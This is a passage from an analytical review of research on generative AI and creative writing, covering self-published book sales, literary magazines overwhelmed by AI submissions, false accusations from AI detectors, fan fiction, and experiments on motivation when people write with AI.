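where $n_{tv}$ is the number of books released in month $t$ by authors who started in month $v$. The term $\mu_{t-v}$ allows for the usual change in authors' output as their careers go on, and $\varepsilon_{tv}$ is what remains unexplained. That leaves $\omega_t$ to show whether authors in a given month were publishing more or less than others had at the same stage. It was stable from 2020 until the middle of 2023 and rose from 2024 onwards.

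The latest version shows that authors' output of books without detected AI held steady, which rules out the simplest form of the explanation that they had handed their writing over to AI. On the whole, they added AI books to what they were already writing. The steady output also suggests that AI has not badly discouraged established authors so far.

Motivation could have fallen without showing up in this result. The result describes groups of authors, so some may have quit while others published more. A novelist who plotted her book with a chatbot and then wrote the prose herself would count as working without AI. Writing and publishing a novel can also take years, especially with a traditional publisher, so some books released in 2025 date from before the surge.

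The study's eight categories also don't include literary fiction, which may face less direct competition from AI books than genre fiction does. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues looked for rare phrases that appear in a handful of earlier books and nowhere online. Such phrases covered 19% of the text in prize-winning and prize-nominated novels, compared with 37% in self-published bestsellers without AI text and 42% in bestsellers with a lot of it. By this measure, the AI books are much more like popular genre fiction than prize-winning novels. Literary magazines and prizes, where many literary novelists start their careers, have had other problems with AI.

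These figures don't include people who never started writing, but they allow a rough inference about them. The total number of books without detected AI has held steady, and so has established authors' share of those books, at least in the eight categories. If those categories are typical, newcomers who write without AI must still be arriving at about the old rate. But if teenagers are losing interest in writing now, the figures might not show it until the 2030s, when they might have published their first books.

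### Pictures are different

Artists seem to have reacted differently. Reimers and Waldfogel contrast their results with work by Goldberg and Lam (2025) on a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that companies buy for websites and advertisements. There too, AI brought in new sellers and gave buyers more variety, but the output of images made without AI fell sharply.

Goldberg and Lam counted images but didn't track individual artists, so Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that some artists may have switched to AI tools. Those artists would have changed their method without losing motivation. Reimers and Waldfogel also cite Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), who found that established creators of anime-style and manga-style art produced less after image generators came out. A switch to AI tools doesn't explain that drop as easily.

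One likely reason for the difference is that customers for stock images rarely care who made them, and an image generator can supply one in seconds. Many readers of novels follow particular authors, and until recently AI could not write a whole novel that many people wanted to finish. If this is right, established novelists have been protected partly because AI novels were poor, and their position may become more like that of illustrators as AI fiction improves.

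### Less money for each book

In the invented example, no human author lost a reader. But readers have limited time and money, and some who chose the new books would otherwise have read the old ones.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues studied 14,419 mostly self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. A large publisher gave them daily sales figures, and they ran the full text of each novel through Pangram's AI detector. The detector found no AI text in 63% of the novels and flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20%. These heavily flagged novels accounted for only 12% of sales in the first three months after release, but their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the spring of 2026.

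The study's most quoted comparison, reported in *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (Rogelberg, 2026), is that the number of novels with sales in a given quarter grew 19-fold over three years, while revenue grew only ninefold. These figures suggest that revenue per novel fell by more than half, but that probably overstates the decline. The sample includes only novels published since January 2023, so at first every one of them was new. By 2026 many had been on sale for a year or more, and novels usually sell best soon after they come out.

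The better test compares novels over the same period after release, from pre-orders to the ninetieth day. Among novels without AI text, revenue per title was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. Because the comparison excludes AI novels, their low sales can't have pulled down the average. The exception was a group combining fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per title rose by 35%. AI text reached this group last and was least common there, which is consistent with AI novels having taken sales from other novels in the remaining genres. But this is only one group, and a fashion for fantasy could have produced the same result. A steady increase in AI novels also doesn't easily explain why revenue rose in 2024 before it fell.

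This is in some tension with Reimers and Waldfogel's data, in which the average use of books without AI stayed about the same through 2025. However, one study counts ratings and the other measures money. Reimers and Waldfogel also include traditionally published books, which may have been less exposed to AI. Self-published genre novelists have probably lost some income per book to AI, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

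Authors also compete for places in Amazon's rankings and recommendations. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a little-known author's book may no longer appear in the list of related titles because so many AI books match the same search terms. In Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), the romance novelist Coral Hart says the algorithm favours authors who can release a book at least once a month. Hart reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 of each. Someone who spends a year on one novel can't match that pace. Some authors were already hiring teams of ghostwriters to keep up, and AI has increased the pressure to publish quickly.

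Amazon limits self-published authors to three new titles a day, which still allows more than a thousand a year. Competition also seems stronger in genres where more novels are in Kindle Unlimited, a $12-a-month service that lets subscribers borrow books. In those genres, the sales lead of novels without AI text over those with a lot of it was 8.5 percentage points smaller. A subscriber pays nothing extra to try an unknown author, so she has less reason to stick to authors she trusts.

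Authors might respond to lower earnings by putting less effort into each book. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which established creators who faced competition from AI produced lower-quality work. The average ratings of books written without AI show no similar drop. So far, self-published authors have probably lost some of the reward for their work without producing less of it.

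### Whether readers prefer AI prose

How much further the competition goes depends partly on how AI prose compares with good human writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two using short passages. Graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes were asked to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 famous authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Three AI models from 2024 received the same instructions. Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, unlabelled, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

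In a second round, the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT separately for 30 of the authors, training it further on all of each author's works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Ordinary AI, closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closer in style | 74% | 80% |

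The figures for fine-tuned AI are the researchers' own estimates, and those for ordinary AI are calculated from their odds ratios. The odds ratios make the preferences sound stronger than they were, because each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the preference. For example, the paper describes the trained writers as preferring human passages to ordinary AI by six to eight times, but they chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one.

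People with years of training in fiction slightly preferred the fine-tuned model's prose to their colleagues' work, and general readers clearly preferred it. Fine-tuning the model and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the writers would have charged. This figure excludes the work of turning the text into a coherent book.

The test favored the AI in some ways. Young novelists don't normally try to imitate Atwood, and a model trained on everything she has published has a large advantage at it. A 450-word passage is also too short to test plot or whether a character still makes sense after 300 pages. General readers barely agreed with one another about which passages were better written, so their preference for AI may not be very strong. But the models tested are now old, and people do buy whole novels that contain a lot of AI text. The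 best-selling one in the Amazon sample sold about 80,000 copies in its first year.

In the experiment, Pangram's detector caught 97% of the ordinary AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. If many self-publishers fine-tune their models, the market studies will count some AI books as human work. Fine-tuning probably wasn't common enough by 2025 to change Reimers and Waldfogel's results much, since detected AI books closely matched the growth in releases, but it will make later counts less reliable.

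### When readers know

Readers in the experiment didn't know which passages came from AI, and Amazon shoppers usually don't know either. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text but doesn't tell customers. None of the 14,419 novels in the sales study disclosed whether it contained any. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues suspect that AI novels would sell less well if they were labeled, but they have no data on this.

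Some readers object to books written by AI. Users of Goodreads, a site for reviewing books, keep public lists of titles they believe AI wrote. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and withdrew it in Britain after allegations that AI had written much of it. Ballard denies using AI. Such accusations can seriously harm an author, but the people who make these lists may care more about AI use than the average buyer of a cheap romance.

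Readers who admire a book may wonder whether AI wrote it, and a writer who works alone can't easily prove that she wrote it herself. She loses credit for her work when readers suspect this. Bluemoose Books, a small British publisher, plans to put an "AI free" stamp on its covers. Such a label could restore some of that credit if readers trust the publisher to check.

### What novelists say

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey of 258 published novelists in Britain that Clementine Collett carried out between February and May 2025. It found that 51% thought AI was likely to entirely replace their work as fiction writers. AI had already reduced the income of 39%, by their own account, and 85% expected it to do so in future.

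Of the novelists who answered, 90% had traditional publishers and 10% published their own books, so they are mostly a different group from the self-published authors in the sales study. They also answered before the steepest part of the surge on Amazon. Novelists who worry about AI may have been more likely to fill in the survey. The questions covered fears and income, not whether novelists were writing less. Most didn't reject AI altogether, and a third used it in their work, mainly for tasks such as looking up information, but 97% felt extremely negative about letting it write a whole novel.

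Much of the lost income may have come from work other than novels. British authors earn little from their books, and Collett says most depend on other work, such as copywriting and translation, which AI is rapidly taking over. This threatens fiction even if readers stay loyal to human authors. A novelist who loses her copywriting clients may have to take a full-time job and give up her writing time, even if she still wants to write.

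## Literary magazines, prizes and fan fiction

Many novelists start with short stories, and small magazines, which pay modestly, are often the first to print them. Clarkesworld, one of the best-known science fiction magazines, pays 14 cents a word according to The Grinder, a site that lists markets for short fiction, so a 5,000-word story earns $700. A new writer usually cares about the editor's approval and her first readers more than the money, and she gains a credit to mention in later submissions. At some magazines, writers also learn from being edited. Extra Teeth (2026), a Scottish magazine that publishes 16 pieces an issue, pays professional editors to work on them with their authors.

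Literary magazines accept few of the writers who submit to them. Extra Teeth receives between 600 and 1,000 submissions in a two-week call. Steffen's *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)* reports that Diabolical Plots received 1,797 stories in July 2025 and accepted 25. People have to read all these submissions, often for little or no pay, and AI has made it much easier to produce more of them.

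### Clarkesworld since 2023

In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions. It had received about 700 stories by people and 500 by machines that month, according to Good e-Reader. Willison noted in *A Concerning Trend* that the problem was worst for magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions, because websites promoting ways to earn money by writing tended to recommend them.

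Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, reopened the magazine in March with a new system, which he describes on the blog where he also published *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026). An automated check that he programmed sends suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads. He bans an author only when he is certain. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and looks harder at that author's next submission. When the check is wrong, he moves the story back to the main queue, and he has published some of these stories. The mistake delays the story by a few hours to a couple of weeks.

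The check keeps machine-written stories away from the magazine's other readers so that they can get on with the other submissions. It isn't meant to save time overall, and Clarke does the extra work himself because he wants new and lesser-known writers to have a way in. He writes that the check has handled surges much worse than the one in 2023.

Clarke's figures for 2025 are the best available evidence on whether people have stopped sending stories. The magazine received 14,805 submissions, about 1,233 a month, which was roughly 130 a month more than in 2024. This total excludes stories that led to bans but includes those Clarke only suspected were AI-generated. The suspected stories also rose by roughly 130 a month, so the number of other stories stayed about the same.

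The number of human stories submitted to Clarkesworld each month in 2025 also seems close to the number before the magazine closed submissions. If 700 human stories arrived in about the first three weeks of February 2023, the monthly rate was around 1,000. In 2025, at most about 1,100 stories a month were not suspected of containing AI text. These figures show no sign of a collapse in human writing, but the comparison is rough. Some of the 2025 stories probably contained AI text that Clarke missed, and writers who find other magazines closed may send more to Clarkesworld. The figures also don't separate new writers from regular contributors. Records that follow individual writers, such as the logs many of them keep on submission-tracking sites, would be more useful for that.

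The magazine accepted slightly more stories, although only 179 reached the second round, 20 fewer than in 2024. Clarke attributes that drop to editors reading a larger share of the first round, since they are pickier than the other readers. The clearest loss was to people who don't write in English. Clarkesworld had held short submission periods in other languages, with very good results, but Clarke has had to put these aside because of the time he spends dealing with AI.

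The first waves of suspicious stories were entirely machine-written and came from outside the United States. Now more of them are partly machine-written, and the United States is the largest source. A story that a person drafted and a chatbot rewrote is much harder to judge than one a chatbot wrote in full.

### Fewer ways in

Other magazines didn't have an editor who could write his own filter. Wild House Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) reports that *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* temporarily closed its online submissions a few months after Clarkesworld did. Others then closed without giving a date for reopening, and some editors turned to writers they already trusted. That is a sensible way to avoid machine-written stories, but it disadvantages beginners, who haven't yet earned an editor's trust. Bards and Sages, a small publisher, closed after 22 years, and AI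 submissions were the "final straw", according to 404 Media.

Some magazines limit the number of submissions they accept. In 2025, Strange Horizons planned to close general submissions after receiving 1,000 stories. It didn't give AI as the reason, but a limit makes machine-written stories more harmful to honest writers. If chatbots wrote 200 of the first 1,000 stories, there would be 200 fewer places for people who wrote their own.

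The team at Extra Teeth also has little time to read submissions. Three people work regular hours, six a week each. If they did nothing else during a two-week call, they would have between two and four minutes for each submission. The magazine also pays two guest readers, and reading can continue after the call closes, but this still leaves little time to investigate whether a piece is AI-generated. Checking a suspicious piece takes far longer than reading an honest one, and the team describes reading so much "empty, inhuman writing" as demoralising. IFWG Publishing's *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026) also complains about wasted time, and its editors say they can plainly see the rate of AI-generated submissions increasing.

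Like curl's maintainers, these editors do work they love for less than it is worth, and people who put in almost no effort are using up their time. Lesley Conner, editor-in-chief of the science fiction, fantasy and horror magazine Apex, felt she had to treat every author as a suspect. In Apex Magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI*, she wrote that for the first time in 15 years of editing she had "truly questioned whether this is all worth it". She resented spending her energy on AI partly because she was also helping to look after her grandmother, whose health was failing. She expects the field to lose good editors and authors. Apex was raising money for another year of issues that month.

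The strictest response so far came from The New Atlantis, an American journal of essays on science and technology. It now refuses text that AI has written or edited, even if AI only corrected the grammar, according to *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026) by Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software. If a piece reads like AI, the editors will presume that it is, and the author has to prove otherwise. *Human authorship is becoming a premium product* (Neely, 2026) adds that the editors say they don't owe authors an explanation for their doubts.

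Before ChatGPT, the journal typically received fewer than ten unsolicited submissions a month. In July 2026 it received 83, and detectors found AI use in a growing share of them. The editors also discovered that a few pieces they had published began as partly AI-written drafts. More people may well be writing for the journal too. Even if three quarters of July's submissions were AI-generated, about 20 would be human, twice the old number. But the editors have to identify the human submissions, and their new rule makes authors do much of that work.

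Not every literary magazine wants to ban AI. The Yale Review's *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence* welcomes submissions that engage thoughtfully or critically with AI, especially if AI is central to the work.

### Disputed stories and novels

In the summer of 2026, several science fiction magazines concluded that one person had been sending them machine-written stories under different names. Solarpunk Magazine's *We Unknowingly Published AI Slop and We're Taking Accountability* describes publishing two of them in the same issue, apparently by different authors. The magazine at first decided to do nothing because the early evidence came from AI detectors, which it considers unreliable and unethical. It removed the stories after other editors gathered more evidence, including the author's refusal to discuss her craft or show early drafts. Translunar Travelers Lounge's *TTL's Statement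 on AI Generated Stories* (2026) relied partly on the author's having submitted several times in one period under different pseudonyms, which the magazine's guidelines forbid however the stories were written.

Swan Tower's *Fast Fiction and Avoiding AI* (2026) recounts that the small publisher Bona Books had also bought more than one AI story for an anthology. Its editors had noticed that the first draft of one had an inactive inner life and badly judged pacing, but they loved the premise. Short Story Rex's *July 2026* (2026), a newsletter about short fiction, argues that magazines invite AI submissions when they publish detailed wish lists of themes and characters, because anyone can paste such a list into a chatbot. That seems right, and it suggests an easy defence for magazines, which could ask for less specific things and judge submissions on the quality of the writing.

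In May 2026, readers accused a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine Granta had published the story online. The judges had picked it from 7,806 entries, according to Boing Boing's *Granta published a likely AI-written story as a prize finalist* (2026). Pangram's detector classified the story as entirely AI-generated. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said the judges might have rewarded AI plagiarism, but that "perhaps we never will know" (The Verge, 2026).

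Book publishers have acted on similar doubts. Hachette dropped the novel *Shy Girl* in March. The detector marked 78% of the book as AI-generated, and the *New York Times* got broadly similar results with comparable software (Shriver, *We've already given up on novels*, 2026). The novelist denies the charge and blames an acquaintance who edited the book (Northeastern University, *Book publishing's AI panic is here*, 2026). *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (University of Liverpool, 2026) points out that a cancellation looks like proof of guilt but may only reflect a publisher's doubt.

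In October the Canadian publisher Boréal cut ties with the author of a prize-winning novel after an outside analysis found traces of AI markers in the hidden data of some of his files. *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that Boréal couldn't establish how he had used AI and said there might never be a definitive answer. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its translation, citing undisclosed AI use (Entangled Text). The author denies that a machine wrote his prose, according to Brinsa's *A Publisher Has Lost Trust in Its Novelist Over AI*.

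The most worrying case for honest writers came in November. An agent withdrew a first novel from sale after a British publisher's detector flagged it as possibly AI-generated, and foreign deals reportedly began to fall through. The author says she wrote the book herself and has 11 drafts (Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag*, 2026), so if she is telling the truth, keeping her drafts didn't protect her.

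### How a good detector accuses honest people

Pangram's detector has a claimed accuracy of 99%. Suppose this means that it flags 99% of machine-written stories and 1% of human-written ones, and that a prize with 7,806 entries uses it. If 1% of the entries are machine-written, the detector would correctly flag 77 of those 78 entries and wrongly flag 77 of the 7,728 human-written ones, so half of the accused writers would be innocent.

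In general,

$$\text{share of flagged entries that are human} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f+pd}$$

where $p$ is the share of entries that machines wrote, $d$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of human entries that it wrongly flags. The table keeps $d$ at 99% and varies the other two.

| Machine-written entries | Human entries wrongly flagged, if $f$ is 1% | Share of all flags | Human entries wrongly flagged, if $f$ is 0.1% | Share of all flags |
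|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77 | 50% | 8 | 9% |
| 10% | 70 | 8% | 7 | 0.9% |
| 40% | 47 | 1.5% | 5 | 0.2% |

A detector's flag is much more likely to be correct at a magazine that receives a lot of machine-written work. But even when machines wrote 40% of the submissions, a detector with a 1% error rate wrongly flags 47 entries written by people.

Makers of detectors advertise error rates well below 1%, so the right-hand columns may be more realistic. But the people most determined to cheat are also the hardest to catch. In the style experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, Pangram's detector caught only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models. If such models wrote 1% of the prize's entries, the detector would flag about two of those entries and eight written by people, even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human entries.

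The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of stories a writer submits. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written stories, someone who submits 20 different stories to magazines that use it has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 2%. These figures assume that a false flag on one story doesn't make another more likely. If the detector instead tends to wrongly flag certain styles, most writers will never be falsely flagged and a few will be flagged repeatedly. Solarpunk Magazine says that false flags are more common for writers of colour, neurodivergent authors and people writing in a second language.

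On 30 November 2026 The Martello Journal, a literary magazine, received an anonymous email alleging that one of its contributors had built much of a prize-winning career on AI. Three days later, the editors apologised to their readers in *We Got Hosed* (2026). They had run the contributor's piece through two detectors, and both gave a 100% probability of AI. They considered it astronomically unlikely that two detectors with low error rates would be wrong across so many of the contributor's works.

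That would be true if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't. A style that misleads a detector once may well do so again, and a second detector may rely on the same features. The editors also mixed the piece with human writing and found that the detectors still picked it out. This is better evidence because it shows that the detectors don't flag everything, but they could still misclassify this particular writer's work.

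The editors handled their uncertainty well. The contributor denied the accusation, suggested that a grammar checker might be responsible, and had no notes or drafts to show. The editors did not name the contributor and asked readers not to start a witch hunt. They left the piece in the issue, partly because their guidelines had never forbidden AI. They were most bothered that they had overlooked the piece's faults because it flattered their opinions.

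Clarkesworld also uses an automated check, but a false alarm there usually delays the writer by only a few days. A writer wrongly flagged at a book publisher can lose her contract, and she may lose her career once her name is public. An error rate that is tolerable for sorting submissions is therefore far too high when the result is used to punish writers.

### Proving that you wrote it

Magazines could instead ask writers for notes and drafts. One reader told Solarpunk Magazine that this wouldn't work for her, because she plots and polishes as she writes and so has no outline or early draft to show. She joked that authors would have to record the equivalent of a time-lapse film of a painting. Drafts are also weak evidence that a person wrote the story, since a determined cheat can ask a chatbot to produce them.

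After removing a story it suspected was AI-generated, Apex Book Company announced in its *AI Statement* that it would not use detectors or request notes, outlines or drafts. If its editors suspect a story after publication, they will talk to the author. This policy treats writers with more respect than such checks do, but risks letting more AI stories through.

New writers have the most trouble proving that they wrote a story themselves, because they have no books published before 2022 to point to. The team behind an anthology on the crowdfunding site BackerKit warned that fear of AI can lead to witch hunts that particularly harm Black and neurodivergent writers and those from the Global South (Arseneault).

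Short Story Rex describes writers who now worry about dashes and other habits that people associate with AI. They are also upset to see magazines reject their stories and accept machine-written ones. A writer who has waited years for an acceptance learns less from a rejection if the editor preferred a chatbot's story, and may be suspected of using AI when a story is accepted.

It is still unclear whether writers are giving up as a result. Clarkesworld's numbers were steady, but the data ends in 2025 and most of the public accusations came in 2026, so this year's numbers will be a better test. The novelist Lionel Shriver thinks many talented young people won't develop their gifts, but she blames the shrinking readership for fiction more than AI.

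### Fan fiction

Fan fiction is a good place to study how AI affects people who write without pay. Its authors write new stories about characters from existing books, films and games, and usually give them away because somebody else owns the characters. Few are trying to build a career, so they write mostly for fun and for the company of other fans, who leave comments. If AI reduces either, they have few other reasons to keep writing.

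Archive of Our Own, the best-known fan fiction site, lets authors tag a work as AI-generated. Jerrentrup and Villalba (2025), in *When a Dialog becomes a Monologue*, counted works with two such tags from April 2024 to July 2025 and found roughly exponential growth. Neither tag covered more than about 6,000 works by the end, a tiny fraction of the well over ten million in the archive. The true number of AI-generated works is surely higher, since the tags are optional and readers may avoid works that have them.

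The growth of these tags doesn't show whether people have stopped writing. Finding out would require counting new works without the tags, the comments each receives, and how many first-time authors post a second story. This should be feasible because the archive publicly displays dates, tags and comment counts. Comments per new work would be the most useful measure, because they could fall while the number of stories was still rising.

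There is good reason to expect a drop, because fan fiction readers often know exactly what they want, such as two particular characters stuck in a snowstorm with a happy ending, and a chatbot can write that on request, as long or as sad as they like. Jerrentrup and Villalba, a cultural anthropologist and a computational linguist, worry that people will increasingly make fiction for themselves alone, so that reading no longer connects them with an author or with other readers. If that happened, fan authors would lose readers even if nobody posted AI stories to the archive.

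But many fans read one another's stories partly to have something to talk about together. Programmers left Stack Overflow much faster than they left the more sociable communities on Reddit, and fan fiction communities are more like those on Reddit. Some people who generate a story for themselves may also enjoy it enough to start writing their own. Jerrentrup and Villalba doubt that people who merely ask for a story gain much from it, and think the benefits depend on how much they take part in making it.

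## Experiments on enjoyment of work done with AI

Fan fiction writers and many open-source volunteers work mainly because they enjoy it, so AI could lead them to quit by making the work duller, even if they kept every reader and user. Researchers can test whether AI makes work less enjoyable by giving it to some people and not others, then asking both groups how they felt. Most of these experiments use short tasks and paid or student participants, and few check what people do afterwards.

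### Interest drops when people go back to working alone

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants in total. Each participant did two different office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, brainstorming ideas, drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for the first task only, while others did both without it (Fortune, 2025). After each task, participants rated their sense of control, motivation and boredom, and independent judges scored their work (Dataconomy, 2025).

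People did better work with ChatGPT. Their performance reviews were longer and more analytical, and their emails were warmer. The improvement didn't carry over to the second task, where they did no better than the others and sometimes slightly worse. Their intrinsic motivation also fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by an average of 20%, according to the researchers' article for managers, reprinted as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. People who worked alone throughout stayed fairly steady.

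These percentages depend on the starting ratings. On a seven-point scale, for example, half a point is 10% of a rating of 5 but 20% of a rating of 2.5, so boredom may not have changed more than interest did.

Wu and colleagues think interest fell because ChatGPT takes over the most demanding part of a task, which is often the most absorbing, and leaves people feeling less in control. But interest dropped when people worked alone, just as their sense of control returned. If a lost sense of control were the main cause, interest should have recovered too.

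A contrast between the two tasks fits the results better. Writing an email from scratch may feel more tedious after watching ChatGPT write something in seconds. Or perhaps using ChatGPT was fun, which raised the first ratings, and people then returned to their normal level of interest. A drop between the first task and the second doesn't show that people who used ChatGPT ended up less interested than people who never had it.

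If contrast is the cause, AI does not affect the enjoyment of writers who never use it. The people most at risk are those who keep switching between working with AI and without it, such as a novelist who uses ChatGPT for copywriting during the day and writes her own book without it in the evening.

### Copying and taking part

In 2026 Lee, Yin, Jia and colleagues compared two ways of using AI. beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* reproduces their abstract. According to Penn State, they recruited about 270 professionals through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Everyone did writing tasks typical of their own occupation. One group worked without AI, another copied AI-generated text (passive use), and a third wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it (active use).

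People who copied the AI's output felt less able to do the work without AI, felt less ownership of the result and found the work less meaningful. Their confidence and sense of meaning stayed low when they went back to writing on their own. People who wrote a draft before using AI gave ratings comparable to those of people who worked without it. But with about 90 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so using AI after drafting may still lower these ratings slightly.

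Copying raised enjoyment and satisfaction at first, but these gains reversed once people had to write by themselves again. This supports the idea that part of the drop in Wu and colleagues' experiments came from losing something people had liked. It also means that people can enjoy a task more while finding it less meaningful, so a study that asks only about enjoyment could miss the harm.

The researchers told people to copy AI-generated text, but copying might be dispiriting no matter who wrote the text. Adding a group told to copy another person's writing would show how much of the effect is due to AI.

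Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) ran the experiment closest to fiction writing, reported in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT the next. On the second day, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working. In the first, ChatGPT supplied the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the student could only approve or reject them. In the second, the student thought of the story and outlined it, and ChatGPT wrote it. In the third, the student and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

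Students who could only approve or reject were the least satisfied. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how far the process let them achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 to 4.31. In essays about the experience, they expressed less pride in their stories, and one wrote that she was "far from proud of" the result. Readers also found these stories less interesting than those the same students had written alone. The restriction saved no time compared with the other two ways of working.

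All three groups used AI on the second day, so the experiment compares ways of using it and can't show whether writing without it is more satisfying. The evidence on satisfaction is also limited because the change in the flexibility rating didn't differ reliably between the groups, and because the students used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old.

Students who planned the story and left the prose to ChatGPT were about as satisfied as those who took part throughout, although one complained that the draft "just didn't have my voice". Inventing the story may have been the part these students enjoyed. A novelist who cares most about sentences would probably be much less happy to leave the prose to ChatGPT.

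People can also feel that work is theirs when they couldn't have done it alone. In the survey *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), respondents compared an AI-assisted task that felt like their own with one that didn't. Only 42% were sure they could have done the first task without AI, compared with 63% for the second. Their sense of ownership depended on who had made the decisions. This is encouraging for people who use AI to make something they couldn't make before, provided they decide what it should be.

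### When further effort stops paying

AI can also change how long people keep working on something. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 artists to illustrate two passages from well-known novels. The artists' average age was 23, and only about a quarter had ever had a full-time job in art or design, though the researchers call them professional illustrators. Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 could use an image generator and the other 51 could not. They had up to 150 minutes for each picture and could win prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. The researchers recorded the work, and experts who didn't know who had used AI scored its quality at 15-minute intervals.

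Pictures made with AI reached an average of 53 points in the first 15 minutes, while those made without it took an hour to reach that score. The advantage then shrank, as pictures made with AI had stopped improving measurably by the end of the first hour and those made without it kept improving for about two hours. Among people who worked the full 150 minutes, AI no longer made a significant difference to quality.

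The next table shows how this can lead to a worse picture. The scores are invented, except that both rows reach 53 at the times Chen and colleagues found.

| Minutes worked | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 105 | 120 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 20 | 35 | 45 | 53 | 59 | 64 | 68 | 71 | 73 |
| Score with AI | 53 | 61 | 66 | 68 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 |

Suppose an artist stops once 15 minutes of work adds fewer than three points to her picture's score. Without AI, she stops after 135 minutes with a score of 73. With AI, she stops after 60 minutes with a score of 68. Her picture is better with AI after any given amount of time, but her finished picture is worse because she has less reason to continue. She also has 75 minutes left for something else.

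Access to AI cut the average time spent on a picture by 24 minutes, and 77% of artists spent less time on the second picture than on the first. Average quality rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance. With AI, 36% of artists produced a worse picture, and most of these had also spent less time on it. Chen and colleagues emphasise these results, but 36% isn't a sign of a general decline, because about half of the second pictures should have been worse if AI had made no difference and nobody had improved with practice.

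The experiment by Chen and colleagues didn't measure enjoyment. They use "motivation" to mean the incentive to keep going, and they argue that AI didn't change the artists' willingness to trade time for quality. Artists were about three percentage points more likely to stop when the previous 15 minutes had improved quality by 10 fewer points, whether or not they used AI.

Their estimates are also consistent with a loss of drive. When a picture had stopped improving, the estimated chance that an artist would quit within the next 15 minutes was about 17% with AI and 10% for the same group without it. In the control group, that chance barely changed between the first picture and the second. But the margins of error are wide, and artists may have stopped because the picture was already good enough.

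People who draw for pleasure get more from it than a higher score, so a flatter curve may matter less to them than to people competing for a prize. They may care more that the link between artists' results on the first and second pictures was weaker among those who used AI (a correlation of 0.13) than in the control group (0.43). If skill makes less difference to the outcome, artists get less evidence that years of practice have made them good.

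In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, a working paper from Venice, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 participants, mostly students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make something just by thinking. Participants' scores on a test of creative ability were related to the ratings of their texts when they wrote without AI, but not when they had ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT improved the texts only for people who sent it queries. Ratings peaked at around eight queries, but participants chose how many to send, so the peak may partly reflect differences between participants.

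Atzori and colleagues also varied the pay. Some participants earned more for a higher-rated text, some competed for a prize, and some could only win a lottery unrelated to quality. This made little difference to the quality of the writing or the use of AI. People evidently try hard for 15 minutes without a bonus for quality, but the experiment didn't measure whether they enjoyed it.

### Less willing to add something

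AI might also discourage people who don't use it. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) told 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands about a campaign to encourage drinking more water, and asked them to rate three slogans for it. Everyone saw the same slogans, but a randomly chosen half read that a marketing professional had written them, and the rest read that AI software had. At the end, participants could suggest a slogan of their own.

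About 26% of participants made suggestions. The AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%, but barely changed how meaningful people found the task (0.07 standard deviations). The researchers' own summary for Brookings, *When people think AI did the creative work*, describes the effects as similar in both countries, but according to the full paper, the fall in suggestions came mainly from the Dutch participants.

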